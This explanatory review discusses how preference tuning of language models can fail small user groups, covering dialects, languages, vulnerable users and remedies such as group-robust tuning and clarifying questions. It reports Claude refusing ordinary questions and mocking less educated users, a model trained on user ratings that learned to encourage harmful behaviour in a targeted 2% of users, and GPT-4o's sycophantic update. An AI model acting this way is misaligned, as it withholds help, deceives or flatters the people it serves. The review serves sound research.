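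Llama 3.3 showed smaller differences between languages than Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3. Qwen3 lost little helpfulness in some languages, but only because its safety training had hardly taken effect there. The questions were chosen to sound risky, so the study does not show that speakers of these languages get worse answers to ordinary requests. As with Bengali, the language was visible in every question, so too little safety data in these languages is a more likely cause than pooled preferences.

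### When users describe themselves

Users with hidden needs can't always protect themselves by saying who they are. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) found that doing so can make answers worse. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of an invented user. They used 1,000 school science questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which test for common misconceptions.

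In one experiment, the biographies differed only in the user's education and country. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
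| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian than for anyone else. Neither trait alone had nearly as large an effect, so a test that varied only education or only country would have missed most of the problem. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama's science score fell by 21 points even for the educated American, which suggests that adding any biography lowered it, but its TruthfulQA scores rose.

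Claude also refused more often, declining to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. For less educated Americans and for educated foreigners, the rate stayed between 3% and 4%. Claude refused to tell one less educated user when ovulation usually occurs in the menstrual cycle, although it answered the same question correctly for others. Refusals did not count as correct answers, so some of Claude's lower accuracy comes from withheld answers rather than wrong ones. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of the refusals to less educated users. In some replies, Claude imitated broken English.

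Poole-Dayan presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2026, according to the MIT Media Lab, but it tested models from 2024. The design is also artificial. One biography begins with a man called Alexei saying in broken English that he comes from a small Russian village and has little schooling. Few people introduce themselves like that before asking a science question. AI models wrote most of the biographies, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the effect. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations can now collect similar details without the user repeating them.

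The researchers suggest that tuning may have contributed to the difference, but the study does not show this, because they did not test any model before tuning. People with little knowledge of a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe, so a model could learn to give less accurate answers to users who seem less educated. The researchers also suggest that tuning may discourage a model from answering someone it might mislead. Prejudice in the pretraining text is another possible cause. GPT-4 showed little of this behaviour although it had also learned from human feedback, so such tuning does not always produce it.

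### Tuning on users' own ratings

Developers can also tune models on ratings from the people who use them. These people should be more varied than hired judges, but tuning on their ratings can create a different danger for a small group. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed personal problems with a chatbot, such as the temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour.

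Even when only 2% of users rated answers in this way, the model learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished the groups by background details in the prompt. Many of these details hinted that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. Pooling the two groups would have protected the 2%, since the other 98% of ratings favoured sound advice. These users were harmed because the model could identify them and their own ratings rewarded bad answers.

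The change did not show up on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily). With 2% of users open to influence, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Williams and colleagues then mixed standard safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, though benchmark scores improved.

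The researchers simulated the users and decided in advance how the 2% would rate answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Williams and colleagues note that paid judges are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Hiding people's identities from the model prevents such targeting, but it also creates the hidden context that makes pooling a problem.

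OpenAI had a problem with user ratings in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,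 said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published no results by type of user, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the update did more harm to tail users. Average ratings from a trial would probably not have shown it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 70 people in a week-long trial of 100,000. Their ratings would barely have moved the average, and some of them might have given a thumbs-up to a reply that agreed with a delusion. But the model flattered typical users too, so the episode is better evidence that quick ratings are a poor guide to anyone's interests than that typical users gained at the expense of the rest.

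### A more direct test

None of these experiments both varied only whose judgments went into tuning and had real tail users judge the answers. A developer could do this with three copies of one supervised fine-tuned model. It would tune one copy on typical users' preferences, tune another on the same number of judgments from a broader group, and leave the third without preference tuning. Tail users, such as blind people, could then compare the answers without knowing which copy produced each one.

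If blind users preferred the copy without preference tuning to the one tuned on typical users, that tuning would have made them worse off. If they preferred the broadly tuned copy to the one tuned on typical users, the choice of judges would have left them with a less useful model, even if both kinds of tuning helped. Asking each question with and without a mention of blindness would help to separate two possible causes, pooling and scarce data. Pooling would be the likelier cause if the copy tuned on typical users did badly only when the question didn't mention blindness, and scarce data would be likelier if it did badly even when the question did.

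Measuring a preference between two copies to within five percentage points takes about 385 independent comparisons. Evaluators could feasibly collect that many from blind users or Tagalog speakers, but for a disease with a few hundred known patients, they would have to recruit nearly all of them or ask each one to judge many answers.

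## Ways to give small groups more weight in tuning

If a remedy works, that is evidence about what caused the problem. If tail users get worse answers because few of them judged the training answers, recruiting more of them should help. If the cause is that training pools everyone's judgments into one reward model, a different training objective might help more. If the model was trained on too little text in a group's language, it has to be trained on more. If the request does not show what the user needs, the model has to get that information some other way.

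### Asking a wider range of people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was an early attempt to broaden preference data. In it, 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 conversations. The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One version of Llama fell seven places when only participants in Asia were counted, and a Mistral model rose seven places when only those in Africa were counted. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

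The researchers then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When only white Americans chose, the average rating across the US population seemed to be slightly higher than when a representative sample chose, but people who were not white were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice when shown with three others.

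Two years later, 530 of these people returned to try models tuned on their own judgments. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a small Llama model that Meta had already tuned. They tuned one copy on all the PRISM judgments, and a second copy in the same way but with a learned adjustment for each participant. Participants talked to the models without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the pooled copy 4.3 points above Meta's version and the personal copy 5.8 points above it. Pooled judgments from a varied group therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the personal copy's gain.

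That counts against pooling always being harmful, but these are averages, and the participants with the most unusual preferences may have gained nothing. The experiment also had no copy tuned on the same number of judgments from typical users, so it cannot show that variety caused the improvement. Part of the gain came from the tuned copies' longer answers, which participants liked, and the pooled copy's advantage shrank considerably after the researchers adjusted for length. Both copies were also more sycophantic.

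### Giving judges a real choice

Recruiting different judges achieves little if they want none of the available answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, someone grieving might want comfort that draws on their faith, or a secular reply. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of these preferences. On average, four answers sampled from the same model included one with traditional values just 15% of the time.

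In an experiment with PRISM's prompts, tuning largely failed to teach models a preference because PRISM's original answers were too alike to reveal it. The researchers replaced the human judges with an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as tradition, and tuned models on its choices. With the original answers, the tuned models expressed that value hardly more often than before. When the researchers instead asked one model to write four answers with diverse values, the tuned models beat the untuned ones in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Neither undersampling nor pooling can explain the failure with the original answers, because the judge's preference was the only one in the data.

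Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, but all five languages are widely spoken, and annotators needed basic English to follow the instructions. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, they made up only 4% of annotators, and 69% of annotators were men. The researchers published subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by disability or illness.

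Developers would have to seek out people in rare situations, because even a perfectly representative sample of 3,603 people would include only three or four with a trait that 0.1% of the population shares. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, so the dataset would hold about 240 from this group, spread over subjects from travel to religion. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a way to choose whose feedback to collect on a limited budget, with extra weight for chosen subgroups, but the developer still has to decide which subgroups should get it.

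### Tuning for the worst-served group

Ordinary preference tuning raises the average reward. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed raising the lowest group's reward instead, which makes a worst-group score the target of training. The method trains a separate reward model for each group, then looks for the model π that maximises

(lowest value of R_g(π) over all groups g) − β × D(π)

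Here R_g(π) is the average reward that group g's reward model gives to π's answers. D(π) measures how far π has moved from the model before tuning, and β sets the penalty for moving.

Suppose that tuning could produce any of three models, with these average rewards:

| Model | Majority (90% of users) | Minority (10%) | Average over users | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
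| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If we ignore the penalty, ordinary tuning would choose A and the new objective would choose C. Most people would probably prefer B, because in moving from B to C the majority loses 0.09 and the minority gains only 0.01. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes an alternative that maximises total benefit while keeping everyone above a floor. With a floor of 0.6, it would choose B.

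To test the method, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices 70% of the time. When the majority was ten times larger, its accuracy for the minority fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. They repeated the test with three pairs of groups, comparing the tuned models with the untuned one. At the ten-to-one ratio, models tuned in the ordinary way won 45–46% of comparisons by the minority's standards, while those tuned with the new method won 56–60%. By the majority's standards, the new method was at most about one point behind the best model tuned in the ordinary way.

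These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and with only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points. A majority would lose more if the two groups needed opposite answers than if their wishes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both.

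Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO for the same purpose in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. Their method gives each group a weight and raises it when the model fits that group's choices poorly. They tested it on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, where it improved the fit for the worst-served countries and narrowed the gaps between countries. The model already fit the worst-served countries less well before preference tuning, so at least part of their disadvantage came from earlier training.

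The same team's tests on artificial data help separate undersampling from other causes. Simply giving small groups more weight worked fairly well when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one had preferences that were harder to learn, the extra weighting made no difference, while the new method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance that group's performance against the average.

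### Why hundreds of groups are harder than two

Both methods work best with a few large groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups about equally well only once the minority reached about 20%. A reward model trained on few judgments is inaccurate, so tuning towards it does not give the group what it wants.

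One method learns general traits of good answers from everyone's judgments, then uses each group's data only to learn how much that group values each trait. This raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. It should help a small group that wants common qualities in an unusual balance, such as accuracy with more brevity. It probably helps less when a group needs something that hardly anyone else has asked for.

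With hundreds of groups, which one scores lowest also depends largely on chance. As in testing, a group with only 20 judgments can come last by chance even if the model serves every group equally well. The objective would then direct training towards that group, although new judgments would probably put a different group last. *TPO* (2026) extends group-robust tuning to allow for unreliable judgments and for changes in what each group asks. This should make training more cautious, but it can't supply the missing data.

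The developer must also know who belongs to which group. Ramesh and colleagues add the user's group to the prompt, so their method needs this information both during training and when people use the model. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid labels by grouping people according to their choices. They train several reward models, assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's judgments, retrain the models and repeat. This sorted the simulated users correctly within four rounds, but the researchers had set the number of groups to two. With real users, the method would probably separate out people who like short answers long before it grouped three people with the same rare disease.

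Grouping people by what they need from an answer could make these methods more practical. People with different conditions might all want short descriptions or plain language, and together they could form a group large enough to train on. Choosing the weights would still be a moral decision, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that high-stakes choices may need public participation.

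### Adapting a model to one dialect

Developers can also give one group its own version of a model. In *DiaLLM* (July 2026), Painter, Srirag and colleagues tried this with dialects. They trained three small open-weight models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, from Jamaica to Hong Kong. They then made separate versions for Australian, Indian and Northern British English. For these, they used supervised fine-tuning on answers converted into each dialect by grammar rules, followed by one of three preference-tuning methods.

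The three methods were DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). GRPO and GSPO generate several answers to each request and reinforce those with above-average rewards. Most of the reward came from a classifier that detected features of the target dialect, and the rest depended on keeping the meaning.

GRPO produced the most dialect features by the classifier's count. But people familiar with each dialect, comparing answers from the three methods, most often chose DPO as the most dialectal for Indian and Northern British English, and GSPO for Australian English. An AI judge never put GRPO first either. The classifier's list came from a catalogue of features that occur in each dialect, whether or not they make a text sound like it. Some of them occur in several dialects, so a model can use many without sounding Indian or Australian.

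People noticed the effect of fine-tuning on a dialect for two dialects but not for a third. Setting ties aside, judges found the version fine-tuned on Northern British English more dialectal than an ordinary version in 87% of comparisons. The figure was 84% for Indian English and 48%, no better than chance, for Australian English. Only two people judged each dialect, their agreement was modest, and they compared answers from just one of the three models. They also judged only how dialectal the answers were, and many dialect speakers do not want dialectal answers.

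Preference tuning affected dialect understanding much less than the earlier stages did. On language tasks converted into African American Language, the Qwen model scored 56.1% at the start, 65.6% after supervised fine-tuning, and between 64.8% and 66.2% after each of the three preference-tuning methods. Llama barely improved at any stage, so more dialect text does not guarantee better understanding. Even where it helps, the developer must know which dialect each user wants, and every extra dialect adds to the cost. The approach also needs a large collection of text and a catalogue of the dialect's features, which many dialects lack.

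### Letting the model ask

None of these methods can recover a fact the user left out. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether a food is suitable without mentioning a health condition that affects the answer. Rewording the question would not help, because only the user knows about the condition.

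People seem willing to answer questions about themselves. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which 163 people discussed their own health questions with AI models. Participants valued being asked for details they would not have volunteered, even when the questions delayed the answer by several turns.

Models still ask clarifying questions too rarely. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), they can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked whether it is, but they seldom ask for clarification. They asked even less often when given retrieved documents. Web search could therefore make the problem worse for a tenant who has not named a state, if the model finds one state's law and answers from that.

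Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models instructed to ask more questions either questioned every user or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their method instead trains the model with two rewards. The first is for asking when a request is ambiguous and answering when it is clear. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which teaches the model to ask for the missing fact.

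A good clarifying question can also make people less careful. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered such questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking the result and were more willing to use it unchanged. They were also more likely to leave in an error on a point the questions had covered. This is especially dangerous for people who already find answers hard to check, such as a blind person asking about a medicine label.

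### Remembering the user

A model with a memory does not have to ask the same question every time. But remembering what someone said differs from guessing what they are like, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that chatbots should make this distinction visible to users. In the PRISM-X experiment, participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on stated preferences and explicit judgments at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

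Profiles can also make answers worse, as happened in the experiment with invented user biographies. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) added user profiles to the memory of 15 models and tested how well they understood emotions. Scores changed significantly for 11 models, nearly always for the worse, and profiles of disadvantaged people changed more answers. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that putting a description of the user in the prompt lowered ratings by 3.6 points, though largely because the answers became shorter.

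Part of the problem is that models treat a label as a description of the whole person. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles led models to give stereotyped answers, while real conversation history partly counteracted this. Adding typical values from an international survey to GPT-5.1's memory raised the share of homogenised answers from 81.4% to 93.3%. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that giving models that process speech a speaker's demographic details helped them adapt when asked to, but also increased stereotyping when the details were irrelevant.

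Storing what a user wants therefore seems safer than storing what group the user belongs to. A blind user could have a chatbot remember "read out the dose and expiry date first" without disclosing a disability. Such an instruction is also more precise than a group label, since another blind user may want every detail. But this approach doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for, such as someone with an undiagnosed illness.

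### Needs the request shows and needs it hides

When a request itself reveals the user's need, as a question in Amharic does, the developer's main task is to supply enough good examples. The answers that Amharic speakers compare must also differ in ways that matter to them. Giving the group extra weight can help if there are enough judgments to learn from. This need not make answers much worse for the majority, because the model can tell the requests apart.

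When a request doesn't show what the user needs, changing the tuning objective can at best produce an answer that suits the small group and other users tolerably well. That may be enough for describing a photograph, where the model could begin with a short description and offer more detail. But sometimes the right answers conflict. For example, the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit differs between states. The model then has to ask the user, use information the user has chosen to store, or say what it is assuming.

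How often a model should ask users about a hidden need depends on how common the need is and how much harm a wrong answer would do. Suppose a wrong answer is 50 times as bad for a user as a needless question. Asking everyone is then worthwhile if more than 2% of users have the need. If only 0.1% have it, a wrong answer would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as the question. A dangerous drug interaction could be that bad, but an overlong description would not. A model can't ask about hundreds of rare conditions one by one, but it can ask a patient whether they have any illness or take any medicine that might affect the answer.
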